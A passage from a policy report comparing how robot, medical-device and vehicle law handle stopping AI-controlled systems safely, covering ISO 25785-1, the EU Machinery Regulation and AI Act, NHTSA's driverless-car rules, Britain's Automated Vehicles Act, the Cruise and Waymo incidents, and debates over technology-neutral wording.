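### The draft standard for balancing robots

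Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing robot standards were written for "static, isolated machines". ISO is drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", defined as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, so it depends on how a robot stays up rather than whether it looks human. It also makes safety without power an explicit condition instead of an assumption.

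In June 2026 the text was a committee draft open for consultation, so its requirements could still change. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that the European standards bodies have also been developing it as a European standard since January 2026.

The draft covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes robots in homes, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction a person controls at all times. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots into particular applications. Both parts will matter, because a humanoid that kneels safely in an empty test hall may not do so in an aisle full of pallets.

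### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive. Its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, 2026). TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two. A robot placed on the market on 19 January must follow the directive, and an identical one placed on the market the next day must follow the regulation.

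Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger "certain safeguard movements", or allow someone to trigger them. For a humanoid, kneeling could well be such a movement. The regulation also allows an operational stop with the power left on, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. This would suit a humanoid that stands still between tasks.

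Other provisions are harder for a humanoid to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall. Losing power or a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall. A humanoid that collapses when its battery runs out appears to breach all three requirements. However, the regulation's general principles allow a manufacturer to fall short of an objective that the state of the art cannot meet, provided the machine comes as close as possible. This exception will become harder to rely on as backup power and kneeling routines improve.

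The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator constantly involved. Such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function, through which a person watches it remotely, though not continuously. This function must:

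- give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and position;
- alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention;
- allow only remote stopping, remote starting, and moving the machine to "a safe position and a safe state".

The supervisor can give these orders only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras. This resembles the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose for agents, except that the maker sets the limits. The regulation requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote order, so basic safety doesn't depend on the supervisor.

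If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. A wheeled cart can easily comply by braking and waiting, but a humanoid that shuts down halfway through a step may fall. Since a lost connection must not create a hazard either, the better reading of the rule is that a disconnected humanoid stops working and gets down safely by itself, rather than shutting down on the spot. Its balance control then has to run on board, because a robot that relied on a distant server for balance would fall whenever the connection dropped.

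### How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation divide robots

The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a machine's safety component. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

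EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* states that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

The move covers only AI that is high-risk because of product safety. If a warehouse robot's software also evaluated the performance of the people working beside it, that function would probably be high-risk under Annex III, and Article 14 would still apply to it directly. The same robot could need a stop function under machinery law and a way for people to override its staff ratings under the AI Act.

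The Omnibus also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but software used only for convenience or better performance does not. A humanoid robot's balance control clearly counts, while the software that lets it chat with staff probably doesn't.

The Machinery Regulation's own stop rules start in January 2027, and even for other products, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't start until August 2028. The gap is therefore narrower than Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* suggests when it objects that legislators gave way to lobbying from the machinery industry and left AI safety "stranded at the roadside". But robot makers don't know how the Commission will rewrite Article 14 for machinery, while makers of other products can already read the article that will apply to them. Until machinery standards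 for AI exist, robot makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

The Commission could use the rewrite to improve the stop duty. Article 14's requirement that a system can be halted in a safe state has to cover credit-scoring programs as well as machines, so it is vague. A rule for machinery alone could refer to safeguard movements, backup power and the loss of a connection.

Medical devices did not get the same treatment. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, objects that they remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. Article 14 can therefore apply directly to an AI system that doses insulin.

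### An insulin pump whose algorithm stops

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, usually every few minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone calculates how much insulin the wearer needs, and the pump delivers it. Unlike the pump in the Spanish guidance, which waits for a doctor to validate each dose, these systems adjust the background dose by themselves.

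Most wearers have type 1 diabetes and make little or no insulin. Pumps generally use rapid-acting insulin, which wears off within hours, so a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can make glucose fall so low that the wearer loses consciousness. Whether it is safe to stop delivery therefore depends on the wearer's glucose at that moment. Many systems protect the wearer by automatically suspending insulin when glucose is low or falling fast. The same suspension is dangerous if glucose is already high and nobody notices.

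When the algorithm stops, for example because it has lost the sensor's signal, a typical system alerts the wearer and returns the pump to a background rate that the wearer and a clinician set in advance, so treatment continues without the algorithm.

This fallback is safe only for a limited time. Suppose the preset rate is 0.8 units an hour, but the wearer is ill and the algorithm has been giving 1.6. After six hours on the preset rate, the wearer has received

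(1.6 − 0.8) × 6 = 4.8 units

less than the algorithm would have given. After a day of hard exercise the error could go the other way. If the algorithm had cut the rate to 0.3 units, six hours at the preset rate would deliver 3 units too many, perhaps while the wearer was asleep.

The wearer is usually best placed to intervene, by checking glucose with a finger-prick test, suspending the pump, or injecting insulin with a pen. A young child depends on a parent, who may get alerts on a phone but can do little about them without reaching the child. The clinician may not see the data until the next appointment. The manufacturer knows the most about the software but cannot see whether a particular wearer has a spare pen at home. If it discovered a fault, switching off the algorithm and warning wearers would be better than switching off every pump.

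### The model, the motion and the power

"Stop the system" can mean stopping the AI model, stopping what the device is doing, or cutting its power. These have much the same result for a chat product, but they can have completely different results for a robot or a pump.

| What stops | Balancing robot | Insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | No new tasks; the robot stays upright if separate software controls its balance | No new dose calculations; the pump continues at the preset rate |
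| The motion or treatment | The robot stops working and either stands still or kneels | No insulin, which helps when glucose is low and harms when it is high |
| The power | The robot falls unless it is already down or something supports it | No insulin, and perhaps no alarm |

The first row depends on the robot's design. Many robots use a large model to choose tasks and a faster program to control the joints, so the robot can keep standing if the model stops. If a maker trained one model to do both, stopping that model would have nearly the same effect as cutting the power. An inspector would need to look at the software to tell the two designs apart, because the robots could have identical bodies and buttons.

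The distinction also matters for the kill-switch bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, which stops only the model. Suppose 5,000 humanoid robots in different warehouses take their tasks from one hosted model, and an emergency order shuts it down. If their software responds by making them kneel, and kneeling works 99 per cent of the time, about 50 robots would fall at nearly the same moment. The damage would be smaller if the robots finished their current step and stood still until staff could attend to them.

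Cutting the power is still sometimes the right choice. If a humanoid's balance software is faulty and the robot is thrashing, a fall may be the least bad result, especially if everyone has already moved away. A second control that removes power immediately would allow for this. It should not be the button that a frightened worker reaches first, because using it safely requires thinking about the consequences, and ISO 13850 says an emergency stop must never require that.

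### Who decides what counts as safe?

The AI Act's wording, a halt in a safe state, allows a robot to kneel and an insulin pump to deliver insulin at a preset rate. It therefore suits both devices better than a rule that required cutting the power, and supporters of flexible wording can fairly count this as a success.

But someone still has to identify the safe state. The manufacturer of a fixed arm can do this once. The manufacturer of an insulin pump designs the fallback, but the wearer and the clinician have to choose the insulin rate. A general-purpose humanoid may need a different safe state for each task. Kneeling is safe in an empty aisle but not on a staircase, and it may be disastrous while the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or supporting a patient who cannot stand alone.

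The robot could choose for itself how to stop, for example by putting down the pan before it knelt. But this relies on the AI working properly just when someone has found a reason to stop it. The Machinery Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change them in ways that could create a hazard. A robot can therefore select from responses that its manufacturer has tested, but it should not invent new ones.

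The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for this assessment, but its rules depend on the manufacturer knowing what the machine is for. It defines machinery largely by a "specific application", and requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its "defined task and movement space". A general-purpose robot appeals to buyers because they can give it new tasks, which the manufacturer may not have foreseen.

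A buyer who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change can qualify, but only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs certain new protective devices or extra measures to keep it stable or strong. If a restaurant taught its humanoid to carry hot oil, the change might not qualify, even though kneeling would no longer be a safe way for the robot to stop.

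The two planned parts of ISO 25785 suggest a sensible division of the work. The maker would specify which positions the robot can reach after a stop, from which starting conditions it can reach them, and how long it can hold them. Whoever integrates the robot into a workplace would decide where it may use those positions and what it may be carrying when it does. If nobody has done this work for a task, the robot should not perform that task.

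A family that buys a humanoid has no integrator. ISO 25785-1 excludes homes, and ISO refers readers to other standards for them, such as ISO 13482. ISO is also working on a draft of ISO 25874, which would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, including robots for people of any age or ability. The maker of a home robot therefore has to do the integrator's job as well as its own, without knowing the house. It can make this manageable by restricting what the robot will do. For example, a robot that has no safe way to stop on a staircase should be designed not to carry a baby down one.

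## How have vehicle rules been adapted to cars without drivers?

Cars have a narrower job than household humanoids, and governments have regulated them for much longer. In the United States, new vehicles must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes them, acknowledged in its *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025 that it had historically assumed a human driver would operate the vehicle. Its researchers had reviewed 81 standards for places where that assumption hinders self-driving cars.

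The assumption remained in the standards even though the 1966 law behind them requires NHTSA to regulate performance rather than design. NHTSA says this is because it sometimes cannot foresee a new technology when it drafts a standard.

### A letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as whoever sat "immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car fitted that description. In its reply, NHTSA (2016) left the text of the regulations unchanged but agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

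The new reading solved some problems immediately. Controls that had to be within the driver's reach now only had to be operable by the software. Another standard says the brake must be "depressed" before the car shifts out of park, and NHTSA accepted that this could be done without a foot.

The brake standard was harder to adapt because it says that service brakes, the ones that slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its software would stop the car just as well, and that a pedal could be dangerous because a passenger might press it and override the software. NHTSA had been able to interpret "driver" to include a computer, but it replied that an interpretation cannot contradict the plain words of a rule. Google would therefore need an exemption, or NHTSA would have to amend the standard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more flexible because it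 refers to a "stop" button "or a similar procedure".

NHTSA also had no way to test some of the requirements it had just reinterpreted. Warning lights must be visible to the driver, but the agency's inspectors had no procedure to check whether a light is "visible" to software. The test for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, measures the angle of the steering wheel. In a 2019 notice, NHTSA considered other ways to run such tests, including a pre-programmed test mode, control from outside the car, and simulation.

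### A condition instead of an assumption

NHTSA's first major revision, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), covered protection in a crash. It did not change the definition of "driver", partly because many standards outside the rule's scope use the word. Instead it introduced the term "manually operated driving controls", meaning controls that an occupant can use to steer the car or set its speed continuously and in real time. A driver's seat is now a seat with immediate access to such controls. If a car has none, the left front seat is a passenger seat, and the manufacturer must give the person in it the same protection as the person on the right.

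NHTSA's rule changed "steering wheel" to "steering control", which also covers a yoke like an aeroplane's, and gave the left front seat a different role. NHTSA also went back to the purpose of the standards and dropped many requirements for vehicles that carry only goods, because they have no occupants to protect. The definition of the driver's seat was more useful than any of these changes. It replaced the assumption that every car has a driver's seat with a stated condition, so the rules for drivers' seats apply only to cars that have one.

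Tesla asked whether remote operation would count as manual control under the new definition. NHTSA answered that it would not, because the controls must be ones an "occupant" can use. A car that someone steers from an office therefore has no manually operated driving controls under these standards, even though a person is driving it.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted manufacturers to keep manual controls until they had proved that automated cars were at least as safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, worried that NHTSA would allow automated cars onto the market without rules on how the software should behave. NHTSA replied that cars with ordinary controls could already use automated driving if they met the standards, and that its rule covered only how to protect the people inside. That was a fair description of the rule, but the gap the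 institute had identified was real. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the government was still working on requirements for behaviour on the road.

### Brakes without a pedal

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed amending the brake standard, more than ten years after it told Google that it would have to do so. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the pedal requirement would apply only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. In other vehicles, on-board systems would have to activate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on a signal from outside the vehicle. Braking would therefore not depend on a lasting connection, much as a humanoid robot with on-board balance control does not need one to stay upright.

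NHTSA has proposed measuring the stopping distance of a car without a brake pedal from the moment its software transmits the braking command, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In cars with a pedal, the measurement starts when force reaches the pedal. The limits on stopping distance would stay the same.

For the timing condition, both measurements cover only the time to act, not the time it takes to notice a child in the road and decide to brake. States test human drivers on those abilities, however roughly, when they issue a licence. No federal standard yet tests them in software, and NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not address whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario".

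The table lists the main changes. The 2026 entries are proposals that NHTSA has apparently not yet finalised. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the wording on gear displays and windscreens, and National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) covers the tyre placard.

| Repair | Old wording or rule | New wording or rule | What changed |
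|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 letter | "Driver" means an occupant | "Driver" means the self-driving system in Google's design | A role |
| 2022 rule, steering | "Steering wheel" | "Steering control" | A part |
| 2022 rule, left front seat | Assumed to be the driver's | A passenger's, unless it has "manually operated driving controls" | A role, through a stated condition |
| 2026, gear display and windscreen systems | Required | Not required in vehicles "without manually operated driving controls" | A part removed, because no driver needs the view |
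| 2026, tyre placard | On the "driver's side" | On the left side | A reference point |
| 2026, service brake | "Foot control" | Activated by on-board systems | A part |
| 2026, parking brake | "Friction type" | Any mechanical means that holds the car on a 20 per cent slope for five minutes | A part removed and the purpose kept |
| 2026, brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat | A role |

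In the last row, passengers take on a small part of the driver's job. NHTSA tentatively concluded that they need the warning to decide whether to use the car. But it wrote in a footnote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond. A robotaxi that braked as soon as someone pressed a button could stop on a level crossing, while one that waited for a good place to park could carry a frightened passenger for another mile.

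The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members license drivers and enforce vehicle safety rules, asked NHTSA to settle this question before letting manufacturers remove the controls. It also wanted to keep manual controls for police officers and firefighters. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to withdraw the proposal.

AAMVA is right that the order matters, because a later rule on passenger stops will be more expensive to meet once manufacturers have designed cars without controls. Its case for the brake pedal is weaker, because a firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking a station entrance needs to move it, and a brake pedal cannot do that. But NHTSA has not dealt with the problem of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews either. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department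 of Transportation has urged developers to fix it, calling a car that cannot safely interact with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

Until the amendments are final, manufacturers can ask for exemptions. Amazon's Zoox has permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years, as Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. In October NHTSA proposed more equipment rules for cars that only software can drive, including rules on cyan lights. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, complains that the changes happen to suit Tesla. Zoox also has such vehicles, so Tesla is not the only company that could benefit, but amending a standard one part at a time tends to help whichever design is ready first.

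### Britain divides the driver's job

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the question of who is responsible. It treats a vehicle as driving itself only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires an overseer who can intervene.

The Act distinguishes two kinds of journey. On the first, a "user-in-charge" sits in the car in a position to take control but is not driving. While the automated feature is engaged, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals the user to take over, it must allow time for the handover, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, perhaps because they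 have fallen asleep.

On the second kind of journey, nobody in the car has that role, and the car may carry only passengers or be empty. A licensed operator must oversee the journey, including detecting and responding to problems. On both kinds of journey, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives. The same company can also be the licensed operator.

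The British Act reassigns the driver's duties more thoroughly than NHTSA's letter does. The letter's treatment of software as the driver settles who must be able to see a warning light, but software cannot pay a fine or help a passenger who feels ill. The Act gives each of those duties to a person or a company. It also makes it an offence for the companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

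Regulations determine much of the detail, including how many staff an operator needs. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so the operator licence has not yet been fully tested.

### Remote help

Companies that run driverless cars employ people who can help from a distance. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes two such jobs. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it cannot handle a situation, for example by confirming that a lane is closed, and the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver's commands must arrive much faster, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. Remote assistance can tolerate a longer delay if the car can wait safely for an answer.

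California's Department of Motor Vehicles made the same distinction in the rule changes it proposed in 2025. Its earlier rules required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has also required manufacturers to run a telephone line for the emergency services and to fit cars with a device that lets officers beside the car talk to a remote human operator. If the emergency services send a message closing off an area, the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

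These duties assume that a company is still connected to its cars and has enough staff to answer. This is reasonable for a robotaxi fleet, which cannot take bookings without a connection. It would be less reasonable for a privately owned car whose manufacturer had gone out of business.

The new United Nations regulation relies more on the manufacturer's evidence. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it combines a safety management system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system is acceptably safe. If a manufacturer's design depends on remote assistants, a good safety case should show that enough will be available. California instead specifies particular connections and response times, which an inspector can check more easily, but meeting them is weaker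 evidence that the help is adequate.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the regulation's approval in June, but the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues these regulations, so the regulation will not bind NHTSA.

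Even with a rule on automated driving, older vehicle rules still have to be amended. By June 2026, experts had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 existing UN regulations so that they fit automated vehicles, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA's review covered a similar number of standards, 81.

### When stopping made things worse

When an automated car cannot continue, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping in the lane or at the side of the road. Two incidents in San Francisco show why this condition is hard to specify.

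On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car reached 7.7 miles an hour while pulling over.

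Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the car was safer stopped, but it moved and injured her further. A rule that simply required the car to reach the roadside would have required that movement. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

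A remote worker could hardly have prevented it. If the car averaged half its top speed, it covered the 6 metres in about three and a half seconds. In that time the worker would have had to see the images, realise that a person was under the car and send a command to stop.

Regulators also depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened, and even a well-designed stop procedure cannot be improved if they do not learn how it failed. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

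The second incident began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and no single car had a serious fault. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars waiting at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

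A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one in the queue will wait

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes.

These numbers are invented, but they show why staffing for an average day is not enough. Requests from driverless cars are not independent, because one power cut can cause a whole fleet to request help at once.

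Each stationary car, considered alone, was probably in a safe state, but a row of them obstructed the street and could hold up a fire engine. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when it was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This remedy would reduce requests for human help, which shortens the queue of requests but makes the software's own decisions more important at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

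### What carries over to other AI systems

The recruitment agent could run into Waymo's problem if a hosted calendar service failed, since hundreds of companies' agents might all pause and ask their managers what to do. Providers can plan for this by testing what happens when nobody answers for an hour. Waiting is harmless when an agent is sending a rejection email, but not when it is halfway through moving patient records between two hospital systems.

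Britain's division by journey also closely fits AI agents, many of which can work either with a person approving their steps or alone overnight. The law could make that person responsible for the steps they approve and a named company responsible for the rest. This would be clearer than leaving the person nominally in charge of work done while they are asleep.

Other parts of vehicle law depend on features of cars that some AI agents lack. A car has a defined task, so NHTSA can measure its stopping distance on a track. There is no comparable measurement for an agent that books interviews in the morning and edits a contract in the afternoon. Countries that apply UN regulations approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against published standards. Both approaches need a reasonably fixed product, so neither suits an agent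 that gains new tools after sale.

The requirement for a licensed operator is also hard to apply to other AI systems. It works for driverless taxis because the service has premises, staff and vehicles on public roads, so the authorities can find whoever runs it. An open-weight agent on a home computer has no licensed operator for the authorities to call, and a licensing rule would be difficult to enforce against the person running it.

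The comparison with driverless cars is closer for agents that do one job. A company that runs recruitment agents for many employers has a defined service, a connection to its product, and customers who could insist on a licence. Regulators could test such an agent on a standard set of job applications, including some designed to make it ask for help, and check whether anyone answers before the rejections go out.

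## Should oversight rules be neutral about technology?

Technology neutrality is the principle that a rule should state what must be achieved without favouring one technical design. The American brake standard shows the attraction of this principle. If the standard had specified only how quickly a car must stop, Google would not have needed to ask about pedals. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) cites a US government order that favours performance standards, which set a result rather than a design, "whenever feasible".

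### Three meanings of neutrality

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that people who call for neutral rules use the concept of neutrality "in a number of divergent senses". Three of these matter for oversight.

One form of neutrality is equal treatment, which means that a law does not favour one technology over another that does the same job. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that this still allows different rules for technologies that differ in a relevant way. For example, because faxes and emails differ in cost, a law can reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails.

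Neutrality can also mean that a rule is about effects. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, describes neutrality as regulating behaviour rather than technology.

Finally, "neutral" may mean that a rule lasts as technology changes. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, considers the principle to be most relevant to legislators, who must make a law general enough to last but definite enough for people to know what it requires.

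A rule can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a law requires every AI system to stop within one second of its user's command. The law regulates effects, since it doesn't mention a button or any other part, but it doesn't treat technologies equally. A chat service can easily comply, while a humanoid robot that needs three seconds to kneel would have to fall over to comply. The law may also become outdated. Once an agent can schedule messages through another company's app, it is unclear what has to stop within the second.

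Legislators could give balancing robots a longer time limit. The law would then mention a particular technology, and it would treat robots and chat services more equally.

### What a rule takes for granted

Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, explains how a new technology can upset a law even when the law's text stays the same. Kaminski borrows the idea of an "imagined regulatory scene" from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. The scene is the typical situation that people have in mind when they write or interpret a law, and the law makes sense against that background.

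Kaminski's main example is photography. Laws put some limits on what people can do with cameras, but much of the protection comes from people usually being able to see the photographer, object to being photographed, or put up a fence. A drone can fly over the fence, and its operator may be too far away to shame. Laws that relied on fences and shame therefore protect people less, even though the laws haven't changed.

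A form-factor assumption can concern a practical detail, such as a bank clerk having to type every loan refusal. The typing created a pause before the letter went out, so no law had to require one. Kaminski discusses Harry Surden's observation that society sometimes relies on an activity being difficult or expensive instead of prohibiting it. Searching paper court records for personal information, for example, was once so laborious that few people did it. Automating loan refusals removes a similar obstacle, since each one costs the lender almost nothing.

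Finding such an assumption does not prove that the law should restore it. Kaminski notes that this way of reasoning can be conservative, because it tends to presume that the law once had everything in balance. The clerk's pause gave time for second thoughts, but the clerk may also have been prejudiced. Opponents of a new rule can also ask why the law should single out the latest technology if it tolerated similar ones before. For example, people could look over fences from helicopters long before they had drones. Kaminski answers that drones are cheap enough to make surveillance pervasive, a difference of degree that may justify a new rule.

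### Three ways an oversight rule can fail

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four types:

- A new activity may need a law of its own, as railways did.
- It may be uncertain how an existing law applies. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman could supply the egg and another give birth.
- A law may cover things that are irrelevant to its purpose, or miss things that are relevant.
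- A law may become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. An 1872 California law conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. The state changed it in 1980 to allow blood tests.

Favaretto Salvador (2026) treats obsolescence as a legal failure caused by change that nobody anticipated. This definition excludes gaps that legislators left on purpose, such as the exemption for simple speaker devices in California's companion chatbot law.

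Applied to oversight, the classification helps to separate three faults that need different repairs. The first is a duty that nobody can perform. The early draft of California's SB 1047, for example, could have required developers to stop copies of a model on strangers' computers. The second is a duty that people perform without achieving anything. A hiring manager who clicks "approve" 600 times without reading has carried out a review, but the applicants are no better off. The third is a law that leaves out a system that does the same harm as those it covers. Bennett Moses gives an example from copyright. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tapes in mind, so the Act did not compensate copyright owners for most of the digital copying that followed on the internet.

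| Fault | How an inspector might recognise it | Would more general wording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can perform the duty | No design complies, or only a dangerous one does | Often, if the rule names a part and other parts can do the same job |
| People perform the duty without achieving its purpose | The records are complete, but reviewers miss deliberate test errors | Rarely, because the wording does not change what reviewers notice |
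| The law leaves a system out | The harm is the same, but nobody has a duty | Yes, though the law may then reach systems that legislators never considered |

Unclear terms can make it hard to tell which fault a rule has. A provider that is unsure whether an API counts as an interface does not know whether it is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

### How general can a rule be?

Bennett Moses tests the limits of general wording with a rule about car brakes. The narrowest version requires every vehicle to have anti-lock brakes. A broader one requires a vehicle to stop within a set distance on a wet road, so manufacturers can use any brakes that work. But this version unfairly disadvantages a car that stops slowly but protects people in another way, such as by detecting hazards earlier. A still broader version requires tests showing that the car will not harmfully hit a stationary object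 that becomes visible to the driver at a given distance. The broadest version tells everyone to act so as to preserve human life, which covers every possible car but gives manufacturers no useful instructions.

The collision rule refers to what a driver can see, so it does not fit a car driven by software. Bennett Moses, an expert deliberately trying to write a neutral rule, assumed a human driver. In 2007, Bennett Moses thought the rule would treat only science-fiction technologies unfairly, such as flying cars and teleportation.

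Bennett Moses advises writing a law around the highest-level goal that still works in practice. How general that goal can be depends on the subject. Rules against the accumulation of market power can be very general and still make sense to a company. But "ensure human oversight" is probably too general for an engineer, who needs to know what the overseer must be able to prevent, and how soon.

### The case against neutral wording

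A general rule can extend official power to technologies that nobody debated. The law professor Paul Ohm made this argument about surveillance in 2010. If a law lets the police collect data by any technical means, it covers each new means automatically. A law that names a technology becomes outdated, and the legislature then has to decide whether to let the police use the newer technology.

This works only if the legislature returns to the subject. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) argues for neutral rules in the main American law on the privacy of electronic communications, which dates from 1986. Forty years of technical change have left gaps and inconsistencies in that law, and Cooper finds that these harm privacy and make the rules less clear for the police. Still, Ohm's concern applies to stop duties. Senator Rand Paul asked whether Kennedy's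 kill-switch bill would affect search engines and medical software, which the bill's supporters had hardly discussed.

Brad Greenberg criticises technological neutrality in copyright law, where American legislation protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". According to Linford's summary, one of Greenberg's objections is that general wording leaves many cases in which it is unclear whether the law applies, and the outcome may depend on how the judge compares the new technology with an old one. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts relied on different legal grounds for each, partly because the services were designed differently. Lawfare reports that courts have also struggled to apply the copyright wording to works made with AI.

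The AI Act's risk categories have a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 study in which experts could not settle the category for nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The study came before the final text of the Act, but some cases are still unclear. For example, an agent that trains a company's employees may or may not count as high-risk education.

Greenberg also argues that neutral wording can hide a choice that favours established businesses. For example, a duty to let a person override each output sounds neutral but suits decision-support screens far better than automated pipelines. Linford replies that legislators may have intended to hold new technology to the old requirements, in which case the neutral wording reflects a deliberate policy. That is a fair answer if legislators knew what they were choosing, but it is less convincing for Article 14, whose main structure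 predates the AI agents it now covers.

Greenberg proposes instead that the law list categories of technology, extend each to anything substantively equivalent, and let an agency decide where new products belong. Linford doubts that this would reduce the uncertainty, since more categories create more boundaries to dispute. A talking robot that books appointments could count as a chatbot, an agent and a machine, so its maker would have three definitions to argue about instead of one.

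### Who pays to work out what a rule means?

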